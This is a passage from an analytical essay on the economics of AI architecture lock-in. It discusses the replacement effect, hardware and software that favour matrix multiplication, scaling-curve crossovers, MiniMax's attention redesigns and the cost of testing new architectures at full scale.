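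The first few rivals may increase the incentive to innovate the most. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2016) studied how mergers and closures reduced the number of hard disk makers from about a dozen to three. In their model, the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. With more than three, it still rises slowly for the most productive firms and in the early years, but often falls for the weakest firms and in the late years. The version published in 2020 also has this plateau above three firms. If AI resembled disk drives in this respect, going from five leading developers to fifty would change their incentives much less than going from one to three.

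Results across whole economies are less consistent. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared competition with patenting in British industries and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, forming an inverted U. They explain this by how far apart the firms are. When competitors are level, tougher competition reduces what they earn by staying level, so they try harder to get ahead. It also reduces what a firm far behind would earn by catching up, so that firm tries less.

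Two later papers with the same main title used American manufacturing data and also disagree with each other. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, while Correa found faster technological progress in more competitive markets. These averages are a weak basis for predicting what a handful of AI developers will do. The distinction between firms that are level with their rivals and firms that lag behind is more useful. Close competition between OpenAI and Anthropic should make both try harder, but it could discourage a developer much further back.

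These studies all measure how fast firms improve or how much they patent. An industry can improve quickly and patent heavily without changing its basic method.

### AI leaders have rivals and short leads

No AI developer has a monopoly, and this weakens the replacement effect considerably. Suppose five leaders share the profit of 10 from the earlier example equally, and whoever first masters a new method gets the whole market, worth 15. Each leader would gain 13 from winning, compared with 15 for a newcomer. Having five leaders therefore removes most of the difference between a monopolist's gain and a newcomer's, and having fifty would raise each leader's gain only to 14.8.

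An AI developer's old profits are also unlikely to last. Arrow's monopolist can keep its profit of 10 indefinitely if it does nothing, while an AI developer that did nothing would lose its lead within months. Its profits would last longer than its lead, because customers don't all leave as soon as another model scores higher. But a rival's next release will eventually take many of those customers anyway, so the developer gives up less by replacing its own product.

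A developer can also put a new architecture into the next version of Claude or GPT, sell it to the same customers and retire the old model on the usual schedule, whereas a smaller disk drive was a separate product. The replacement effect would be strong mainly if the new method made AI so cheap that prices collapsed. A leader would then have a lot of revenue to lose, but could protect it only until someone else found the method.

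These calculations assume that the winner can keep the method to itself. Gilbert concludes that when rivals can use an innovation too, firms in concentrated industries often have a stronger incentive to innovate, because each firm then benefits mainly through its own sales. A cheaper way to run models would therefore still be worth most to the largest developers.

### Chips and long contracts

A developer deciding whether to switch architectures should consider how much its chips could earn after the switch, which depends on whether the new architecture can use them. Money it has already spent should not affect the decision, because that money is gone either way.

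If a leader's existing chips can run the new technology, having many of them favours early adoption. The leader can start experiments at once with its own staff and data, while a newcomer must first raise money and find a supplier. Disk-drive incumbents had a similar advantage, and far fewer of them would have adopted the new drives without it.

If a new method needs different chips, a leader with long contracts for its present chips has a reason to delay switching. Suppose it has agreed to pay $4.50 an hour for those chips for five years, and a new kind could do the same work for $2 an hour. A newcomer would choose the new kind. The leader has to pay the $4.50 either way, so switching would save it money only if it could rent out the old chips for more than $2 an hour. In 2026 it probably could, because chips were scarce. But if most developers switched at the same time, few would want the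 old chips, and the leader couldn't rent them out for that much.

This is the part of DeepMind's argument about stranded assets that holds up best, though it applies to any number of firms.

More efficient methods threaten the owners of chips more than the laboratories that rent them. If a new architecture needed a tenth of the computing power and demand for AI didn't grow enough to compensate, the rental value of chips would fall. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay less for new capacity, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would earn less from the chips they rent out. Both effects would apply to Google, which develops models and rents out chips. The replacement effect may therefore be strongest among the companies that supply and finance the leading laboratories.

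### When revenue depends on being best

Customers pay much more for slightly better models, so a leader could lose a great deal if a rival finds a superior architecture first. This pushes the leader to adopt new architectures early. In the version of Reinganum's model with a drastic invention, an incumbent that earns only 2 now because it shares the market has an incentive of 13 + 15k, compared with 15 + 15k for a newcomer. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success per year, the incentives are 88 and 90. On incentives alone, such a leader would be hardly any slower than a newcomer.

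The same pressure makes a bad switch expensive. If a leader built its main model on a new architecture and the model turned out worse, it would lose customers, while a start-up would lose only its investors' money. A large developer can reduce the risk by training one model on each architecture. Arrow similarly argued that corporations with many small research projects in effect insure themselves. Whether this works for AI depends on how large a training run is needed to test the new architecture.

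Fast copying gives leaders a reason to wait for someone else to pay for that test. Suppose a convincing test costs 2, and a cheaper architecture would add 5 a year to the profits of each of five leaders until competition forced them to pass the saving on to customers. A leader that paid for the test would recover the cost in about five months. If fifty developers shared the same market, each would gain only 0.5 a year and need four years to recover it. Few would expect to keep the saving that long, so all fifty might wait, even though any one of the five leaders would have paid for the test.

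## How chips and software favour the existing architecture

A developer will pay for a full-scale test of a new architecture only if it looks promising in small tests, which run on chips and software built for older methods. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, named the resulting bias. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. The losing ideas weren't necessarily better either. *The Giant Hippocampus* describes the effect more modestly, saying that it changed which ideas were cheap and convenient enough to develop.

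### From backpropagation to the GPU

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks, which won wide acceptance only in the 2010s even though their algorithms were decades old. Researchers invented backpropagation, the backward step in training, in 1963, then reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks, which suit images.

Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which takes a huge number of simple calculations that can all run at once. The CPUs of the time were good at complicated instructions but worked through them one after another. All their data also passed through a single channel to memory, which was too slow for networks with many layers.

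Some researchers were calling for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s. Most of the special-purpose computers that companies and governments built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, favoured logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI. A few groups made chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving the chips. Software also favoured logic programming. Students learned LISP and Prolog, which are good for logical rules, while neural network researchers mostly had to write in low-level languages.

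Chips made for video games turned out to solve the problem. Manufacturers had developed GPUs to draw graphics, which also takes many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

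For a long time, neural networks lacked large collections of labelled images as well as suitable hardware, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different machines. But a hardware lottery can happen without a concentrated AI industry. Neural networks struggled for decades while the field was made up of many independent university groups, which all had much the same processors.

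### Why fewer operations can take longer

GPUs have since become specialised for neural networks. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers in its matrix units, but only 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary arithmetic units, according to *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*.

Transformers keep the matrix units busy because most of their work is matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times once the chip has fetched it. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which at two bytes per number comes to 6n² bytes. The arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, is therefore

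2n³ / 6n² = n/3

For matrices with 3,000 rows and columns, that is 1,000 operations per byte. An H100 needs about 295 to keep its matrix units fully occupied. Below that level they spend part of their time waiting for data. If the chip can calculate and move data at the same time, the slower of the two sets the running time:

time = the larger of (operations / arithmetic speed) and (bytes / memory bandwidth)

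Suppose method A uses matrix multiplication. Method B does the same job with a tenth of the operations, but it can't use the chip's matrix units and it moves more data. An H100 can move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Bytes moved | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Arithmetic intensity | 500 | 10 |
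| Time for arithmetic | 1.0 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Time to move data | 0.6 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Running time | 1.0 ms | 3.0 ms |

Method B takes three times as long as method A. It would still be slower with faster memory, because its arithmetic alone takes longer than the whole of method A.

Google DeepMind's researchers met this problem when they trained the recurrent models in *Griffin* (2024) on a Google chip, the TPU-v3. For each number in its running summary of the text, the recurrent layer performs six operations and moves eight bytes, or 0.75 operations per byte. Even the chip's non-matrix units can perform 4.2 operations per byte, so they were idle more than four-fifths of the time. The team wrote code that kept the summary in the chip's fast memory, which made this step almost three times as fast and cut the training time of a fully recurrent model by 10 to 20 per cent.

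Doing more arithmetic can sometimes make a computation faster, if it makes better use of the chip. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, compared several ways of computing linear attention. Processing the text token by token generally takes the fewest operations, but it uses the chip poorly. They split the text into chunks, used matrix multiplication within each chunk and passed a summary from one chunk to the next. Their version ran faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised program for full attention, even on texts as short as about 1,000 tokens.

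### Training and generation

Idle matrix units are mainly a handicap in training and in reading prompts, when a model can process many tokens at once. A model writes one token at a time, and then memory holds back transformers too. *Griffin* gives an approximate formula for moderate numbers of users:

time per token ≈ (size of weights + number of texts × stored data per text) / memory bandwidth

A transformer's stored keys and values grow with the text, while a recurrent or state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary. A model built from such layers can generate long texts faster than a transformer because it moves less data, even though it leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

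Much of the chip's capacity sits idle. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the intensity of Mamba, a family of state-space designs, as about 2.5 operations per byte when generating text. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives half that figure because it counts both reading and writing the summary. Serving more users at once doesn't raise the intensity, because each text has its own summary.

Lahoti and colleagues used the spare capacity to improve the model. One version of Mamba-3 performs up to four times as many operations per token as its predecessor in about the same time. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the extra operations raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over the standard Mamba-3. But the core step takes about twice as long in training.

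### How software and the next chip follow the winner

Each operation on a chip needs a kernel, a small program that fits the work to the chip's memory and arithmetic units. Compilers generate some kernels, and engineers write the most important ones by hand. Serving systems, which share chips among many users, also need tuning. Gaps in this software contributed to the Chinese developer MiniMax's return to full attention. By 2024, transformers had benefited from seven years of such work by researchers and large companies, according to GoombaLab's *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV*.

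The speed-ups that engineers still find show how uneven this effort has been. The PyTorch team, which maintains a widely used neural-network library, reported that merging five kernels into one made the core module of Mamba-2 between 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast. The remaining gains for attention are much smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3 per cent over the leading attention code for Nvidia's B200 chip. A developer that compared the two architectures before anyone had tuned the newer one could easily choose the wrong one.

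Chip designers reinforce this advantage because they have to plan years ahead. Hooker puts the typical cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the development time at two to three years, and says that a chip makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) points out in *Beyond Moore's Law* that algorithms often change within weeks or months. Designers therefore look for an operation that customers will still need years later, and matrix multiplication is the safest choice.

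Nvidia has sped up matrix multiplication so much that computing exponentials, which attention needs for softmax, has become a bottleneck. In each processing block of the B200, the matrix units perform 8,192 operations per clock cycle, twice as many as in the previous generation, but the units that compute exponentials still manage only 16, according to *FlashAttention-4 and the Challenge of Asymmetric Hardware Scaling* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). With keys and values 128 numbers long, each attention score takes 512 matrix operations and one exponential. The matrix work used to take twice as long as the exponential, and on the B200 they take the same time. Doubling the speed of the matrix units again would therefore do little for attention. Zadouri and colleagues had to redesign the attention code for the new chip. So the hardware favours matrix multiplication more than it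 favours the transformer, and another architecture that relied on the same operation could benefit just as much.

### What few designers and few customers add

All of this could happen with any number of AI developers, but concentration adds to it by giving a few organisations' needs a lot of weight. Most AI computing power comes from Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's largest customers are the cloud companies that supply the leading laboratories. If those laboratories expect to run transformers in three years, Nvidia has little reason to add features for an architecture that only small groups want. Concentration makes a difference here only if smaller customers would have wanted a different architecture.

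A large developer can also more easily pay for a different kind of chip. Even a chip that cost $800 million to design, ten times Hooker's upper figure, would take only about 8 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter. A developer that spends a hundredth as much would need its whole computing budget for about two years.

Google has a further advantage because it develops both models and chips, so its engineers can adapt each to the other, a practice known as co-design. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of the original TPU, which Google developed alongside its TensorFlow software. On neural networks, the TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as ordinary processors of the time. A company that develops both models and chips could plan a new architecture and its chip together, while a start-up has to use the chips that are on sale.

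### Chips for a single architecture

Some designers have specialised their chips for transformers, not just for matrix multiplication. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Anyone who bought many of these chips would have a strong reason to oppose a change of architecture.

A transformer chip can still support several types of attention. The research chip in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) has engines for matrix multiplication and softmax, but software decides whether a token attends to all earlier tokens or only nearby ones, and how many attention heads share the same keys and values. Such a chip could accommodate many changes to a component, but a change of architecture family would be harder because a state-space layer does not use softmax and needs an efficient way to update its summary of earlier tokens.

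Designers of specialised chips must also divide chip area among the transformer's operations. *LENS* (2026) explains that giving more area to softmax and normalisation leaves less for matrix units, although those two steps account for only a small fraction of the computation.

Researchers also design hardware for alternatives to the transformer. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several projects, including MARCA, a chip design with special support for Mamba's operations. But even some proposals for radically different hardware are designed for the transformer. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes memory arrays that would store a transformer's keys and values and calculate attention in place, using analogue signals.

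### The dispute over a common platform

In an October 2025 essay for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind weigh the benefits and risks of relying on matrix multiplication. They warn that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces to it. Chip companies build for the methods researchers already use, so an alternative without users never gets good hardware. If the favoured approach then reaches a limit, the field has nothing else ready. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also note that access to large clusters increasingly determines who can pursue which research.

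On the other hand, a common platform lets improvements accumulate. A team that can express its idea as matrix multiplication can use decades of existing work on chips and compilers, and ideas compete on more equal terms when they all run on the same machines. On this view, luck played little part in deep learning's success, which came from its ability to improve with more computation.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg lean towards the first view. They suggest that transformers need a breakthrough like k-d trees, a way of organising data that sped up the search for similar items about as much as four decades of better hardware did. The comparison is not very convincing, because Keles and colleagues' proof makes a similar shortcut for attention itself unlikely, though a replacement for attention could still provide one.

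Both arguments can be right, but about different sizes of change. A common platform makes it easier to try a new attention mechanism or a hybrid model, and relatively harder to try anything that can't use matrix multiplication. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg recommend making the successful chips more general, which is how GPUs moved from graphics to science and then to AI.

### How far alternatives can adapt

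Google's and Amazon's chips reduce developers' dependence on Nvidia, but they are also designed mainly for matrix multiplication. Amazon's Trainium is built around a matrix unit, and Google's TPU v6e needs about 574 operations per byte to stay busy, nearly twice as many as the H100. More chip designers would therefore give developers of a new architecture more suppliers, but not necessarily more suitable chips.

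Moving between these chips has also been difficult. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested samples of functions from three popular software libraries on GPUs and TPUs. On TPUs, 44 per cent of the PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests, and 81 per cent of those that could be compared ran more than ten times slower than on a GPU. Almost all the functions from JAX, Google's own library, worked on both chips. The tests were tiny, some lasting less than a millisecond on a GPU, so the results probably overstate how much a real training run would slow down. The software has also changed since 2023.

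At least one alternative architecture, Mamba-2, now looks less dependent on hand-written kernels. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching* (Santoni and Thapar, 2026) describes running it on a TPU and an Nvidia GPU from the same code, without any such kernels. When generating text on the TPU, it used up to 64 per cent of the memory bandwidth. The tests covered models of at most 2.7 billion parameters and mainly measured inference. The approach works because Mamba-2 consists largely of matrix multiplication, which compilers already handle well.

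Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, called the hardware and software techniques tailored to transformers a major obstacle for new architectures, and designed Mamba-2 to use those techniques. They replaced the many separate rates at which the summary fades over time with a single rate for each part of the layer, which let them rewrite most of the calculation as matrix multiplication. The new layer ran two to eight times as fast as the original Mamba's. It matched the speed of FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000.

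The change made Mamba-2 slightly less expressive, and Lahoti and colleagues report that it performs worse than the original at the same inference cost. They also found that Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on simple arithmetic tasks that require tracking a changing state. Mamba-3 solves these tasks almost perfectly and still uses matrix multiplication, so researchers could recover at least some of what they lost by simplifying state-space models. Several large hybrid models now use Mamba-2 or similar layers.

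Ideas that can't be adapted in this way may never be properly tested. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. It is still unknown whether they would have been better on suitable hardware.

AI-written kernels could make it cheaper to give new architectures a fair trial. The work suits AI agents because a kernel's correctness and speed can be tested automatically. Some of this effort is going into attention. *AVO* (2026) describes AI agents that search for faster attention kernels, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) presents code written with the help of generative AI. Newer architectures have more to gain, since experts have spent much less time on them, and a small group could use agents in place of kernel specialists it can't afford. But even with a perfect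 kernel, method B would be slower than method A, because its arithmetic alone takes 1.5 milliseconds on an H100.

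## What it costs to test and adopt a new architecture at full scale

Even with good kernels, a test of a new architecture is fair only at the model size tested. One architecture can be better in small models and another in large ones, so a developer may not know which to choose for its next main model until it has paid for a training run of similar size.

### Why small tests mislead

Researchers usually compare architectures by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls as training compute C grows, towards a floor set by how unpredictable the text is. The part above the floor roughly follows a power law:

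loss above the floor = a × C^(−α)

The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets its steepness. An architecture with a higher a and a larger α than its rival performs worse at small scale but better at a large enough scale.

Suppose the established architecture follows 1.00 × C^(−0.05) and a new one follows 1.10 × C^(−0.07), with C in units of 10^20 FLOP. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.10, so C = 1.10^50, or about 117, which is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The costs below assume, as before, H100s that run at 35 per cent of their peak speed and rent for $4.50 an hour.

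| Training compute (FLOP) | Established | New | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 1.100 | $360 |
| 10^22 | 0.794 | 0.797 | $36,000 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | 0.577 | $3.6 million |
| 10^26 | 0.501 | 0.418 | $360 million |

The new architecture needs about four times as much compute to match the loss the established one reaches with 10^20 FLOP, but the established one needs 37 times as much to match the loss the new one reaches with 10^26 FLOP. A group that could spend only a few thousand dollars on each run would therefore give up the design that is better at large scale.

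Training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves helps, but a small error in a slope greatly changes where the curves cross. If the new architecture's exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.07, the curves would cross at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a hundred times as much compute.

Developers learned early to distrust promising results from small experiments. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google re-tested many published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference. A year later, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best at one size was not always best at another.

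Estimates of algorithmic progress tended to assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) considered changes in the scaling exponent, which describes how fast loss falls as compute grows, and judged them negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, with at most 29 million parameters. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Undoing four later refinements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent.

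Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Combined, all the innovations they considered cut it by a factor of 3,360, but that total is very uncertain. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they made the difference between the two slopes a quarter smaller or larger.

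They conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better algorithms, and that a breakthrough may look modest until someone tries it at scale. Their experiments are a partial counterexample, since the final ones took three days on eight old GPUs and still showed the transformer's steeper slope. But the transformer was already ahead in those small models, and an architecture that started behind would have been much easier to dismiss.

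### MiniMax leaves full attention and returns

The Chinese developer MiniMax has published unusually detailed accounts of its attempts to replace full attention. For its January 2025 report, *MiniMax-01*, it trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens to compare full attention, a linear version called lightning attention, and a hybrid with full attention in every eighth layer. The purely linear models did about as well as the others on most tests but were poor at finding a particular passage in a long text. The hybrid models did better at this than full attention.

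MiniMax also fitted loss curves to these experiments:

full attention: 3.7087 × C^(−0.0798)
hybrid: 3.4797 × C^(−0.0763)

The hybrid had a lower loss than full attention at every size tested, but the curve for full attention is slightly steeper. If C, the compute in MiniMax's formula, is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), which fits the model sizes in the report, the curves cross at about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, fourteen times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the slopes differed by just 0.001 more, the curves would cross at about 10^26 FLOP. The formula also omits the minimum achievable loss, so at that scale both curves predict a lower loss than any model could reach. The fits therefore couldn't show which architecture would perform better at the frontier.

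The hybrid also did better in a larger test. MiniMax trained two models on a trillion tokens each. Both had 28 billion parameters, with 5 billion active for each token. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks. Each run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $110,000 of computing at the price used above.

MiniMax then built a hybrid with 456 billion parameters on a cluster of 1,500 to 2,500 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Existing software for training and serving models was designed mainly for full attention, so the company had to redesign it. The model could handle a million tokens at once.

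The next problem appeared in reinforcement learning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the company turned the hybrid into a reasoning model that needed about a quarter as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. At first the model's rewards did not rise, because the code that generated answers and the code that trained on them gave different probabilities for the same tokens, with a correlation of only about 0.9. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer and raised the correlation to about 0.99 by storing that layer's numbers at higher precision.

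The company had not seen this problem in smaller models with full attention. Those models also lacked the hybrid's mixture-of-experts design, so the comparison doesn't show that linear attention caused it. The successful reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent. That figure excludes finding the fault and further pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens.

In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led its pre-training, explained the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. MiniMax's earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts to reach an answer). MiniMax devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun did not know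 whether the test would still predict performance in larger models, or what other weaknesses it missed. Neither he nor the technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives a figure for the original weakness.

Even a hybrid of equal quality would have been harder to serve, for three reasons:

- **Low precision.** Developers save memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Linear attention is more sensitive to the resulting errors, because it keeps updating one summary of the whole text.
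- **Prefix caching.** When many requests begin with the same text, a server can save its work on that text and reuse it. A transformer's stored keys and values can be cut off at any token, but a linear layer's summary is useful only at the point where the server saved it.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small module guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. After a wrong guess, a transformer can drop the last keys and values, while a linear layer has to restore an earlier summary.

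Sun thought that all three problems could be solved. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also treats them as gaps in current software rather than limits of every efficient design. He points out that prefix caching is especially valuable for coding agents, which read the same files repeatedly.

### What the tests for M2 and M3 measured

MiniMax also tried a different hybrid for M2, in which some attention covered only nearby tokens, known as sliding-window attention. It converted full-attention models to this design and continued training them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The results depended heavily on the length of the text:

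| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer that tested only on short texts would have found no reason to keep full attention. At M2's size, a trillion tokens of extra training takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and costs roughly $210,000, compared with about $6 million for M2's full pre-training. Converting an existing model is therefore a cheap way to test a new design, but the test may be biased towards the old one. Sun reported that the model had learned to look up distant tokens early in pre-training, and that further training could hardly change how it did so.

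MiniMax's next design gives some evidence of this bias. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention used in M3, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small selector scores all earlier blocks and picks 16, always including the current one, and the model applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048. The team tested the design on models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. They trained one model with full attention and one with sparse attention from scratch, each on 3 trillion tokens. They trained a third with full attention on 2.6 trillion tokens, then switched it to sparse attention for the last 400 billion.

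The model trained from scratch with sparse attention beat the full-attention model on 24 of the 30 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, code, images and video. The model converted from full to sparse attention won on 14, lost on 15 and tied on one. Many of the differences are small and could be due to chance, but a developer that had tried only the conversion would have concluded that the new design was no better. The conversion cost about $50,000 in computing, given an existing full-attention model, while training from scratch cost about $390,000.

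On texts of a million tokens, sparse attention cut the attention work per token by a factor of 28.4. On H800 GPUs, it processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. The selector still scores every pair of tokens, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. At a million tokens, it already accounts for most of the remaining attention work, so longer texts would add little to the 28-fold saving.

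### What the case shows about switching costs

MiniMax went from a linear-attention hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention in about a year and a half. So a developer well outside the top group can afford to change its attention mechanism repeatedly, even if it has to rewrite much of its software. MiniMax was going to train new models anyway, so switching mainly added the cost of experiments and engineering, and the risk of releasing a worse model.

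These costs still seem to have influenced which alternative MiniMax chose. Lai and colleagues kept ordinary attention within the selected blocks partly to reuse existing software and hardware. The sparse design changes a component of the transformer, a smaller departure than the linear hybrid. This is the choice one would expect from lock-in without market power, since MiniMax had no dominant position to protect and relied on the same software as everyone else.

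Lock-in can't fully explain why MiniMax dropped its first hybrid for full attention, because the hybrid also had a weakness in reasoning. Linear attention may still work in large models, since Alibaba and Moonshot have released large hybrids with other kinds of linear layers. MiniMax may have chosen the wrong version or abandoned it too early. With a larger budget for experiments, it could have kept developing the hybrid while it trained M2 with full attention.

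### Who can pay for proof

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to final training runs, which left about $4.5 billion for experiments and other development work, including "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final one. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's spending with its own estimates of what it cost to train each model released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The total is uncertain, partly because, as Epoch AI notes, the press reports were based on projections.

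At the prices used above, $4.5 billion would pay for about 1,250 training runs of 10^24 FLOP or 12 of 10^26. A developer with a hundredth of that budget could afford 12 runs of 10^24 FLOP and none of 10^26. In the example with crossing curves, that developer could show that the new architecture was better only by spending most of its budget on the test, and it could not show this at all if the curves crossed at 10^25 FLOP.

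A failed run also sets a leader back less than it does the smaller developer. One failed run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than a thousandth of OpenAI's experimental budget, but a twelfth of the smaller developer's. MiniMax's experience suggests that one run is rarely enough, because a new architecture can fail in pre-training, in reinforcement learning or when serving customers. At each stage, a bug in the code may look like a flaw in the design.

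Concentration lets the organisations with the most compute prove an alternative architecture sooner than anyone could if the same chips were spread over fifty developers. But outsiders may be unable to prove theirs, however good it is, and then depend on a leader to take an interest. Whether the field as a whole moves faster depends on whether the leaders use their budgets to test architectures very different from today's, and the estimates of their spending don't show whether they do.

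Secrecy makes the outsiders' position worse. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. But the leader must first reveal its method, or enough of it for others to guess. Leaders have even less reason to publish failures, so several smaller developers may each pay to test the same failed approach. MiniMax's account of its failed hybrids is useful to rivals because it can save them that expense.

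### Whether AI researchers lower the cost

AI systems now do part of this work. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2.7 handles 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work of running and adjusting experiments in the company's reinforcement-learning team. People plan the experiments and make the main decisions, while the model reads logs, diagnoses odd results, fixes code and changes settings. An agent that did this well might have found M1's mismatched probabilities sooner and reduced the computing wasted on failed runs.

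M2.7 can also improve software over long periods without help. In one experiment it spent 100 rounds analysing failures and revising an internal programming tool, which raised the tool's score on MiniMax's tests by 30 per cent. It also won medals in an average of two-thirds of 22 machine-learning competitions over three attempts, compared with about half for its predecessor, M2.5. Each competition ran for a day on a single modest GPU, so the results are better evidence of how it handles small experiments than of how it would test an architecture at scale.

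The saving from using AI agents depends on how much of a test's cost is labour. Suppose a new architecture needs $5 million of engineering before anyone can test it properly. Computing for a run of 10^22 FLOP adds $36,000, so agents that did all the engineering for almost nothing would remove nearly the whole cost. Computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP adds $360 million, so the same agents would save little more than 1 per cent.

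AI agents would help small groups most at the early stages, where the agents could write kernels, add prefix caching and run small comparisons. These groups would then have more good candidates for large tests, but no more money to run them. A leading developer with the same agents could also test the best candidates at scale, and it could run more agents.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of an extreme case, in which better algorithms are useless without the compute to exploit them:

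capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If agents raised A to 40 while T stayed at 10, capability would still be 100. If T also rose to 40, capability would be 1,600. Under these assumptions, automated research would add almost nothing for a developer that could not get more chips.

Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than that, and the dependence may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. The same paper suggests that the field may have found methods that favour large models because developers were making their models larger. Agents working for a small developer could search for methods that work well at a scale it can afford, and the developer could then show that they work without needing a leader's help.

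## Whether AI research has narrowed

Someone has to be working on a new architecture before anyone can pay to test it at full scale. Economists have several explanations for why researchers crowd into one direction even when everyone would gain from more variety. In some of these explanations, crowding gets worse as the number of competitors rises, contrary to what critics of concentration usually assume.

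### Why researchers crowd together

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, begin with two researchers and two problems, one worth 10 and the other 5. Whoever solves a problem gets its full value. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If both work on the same problem, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only 60 per cent, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

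| | Expected total value | First researcher expects | Second researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the problem worth 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| One on each problem | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The second researcher's expected reward rises from 2.5 to 3 by joining the first, but the expected total falls from 7.5 to 6. Joining raises the chance of solving the bigger problem by only 10 percentage points, which adds 1 to the expected reward from that problem. The other 2 that the second researcher expects comes out of the first researcher's expected reward.

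In general, let H and L be the values of the two problems, p the chance of success for one researcher and q the chance for two. Both researchers choose the more valuable problem if

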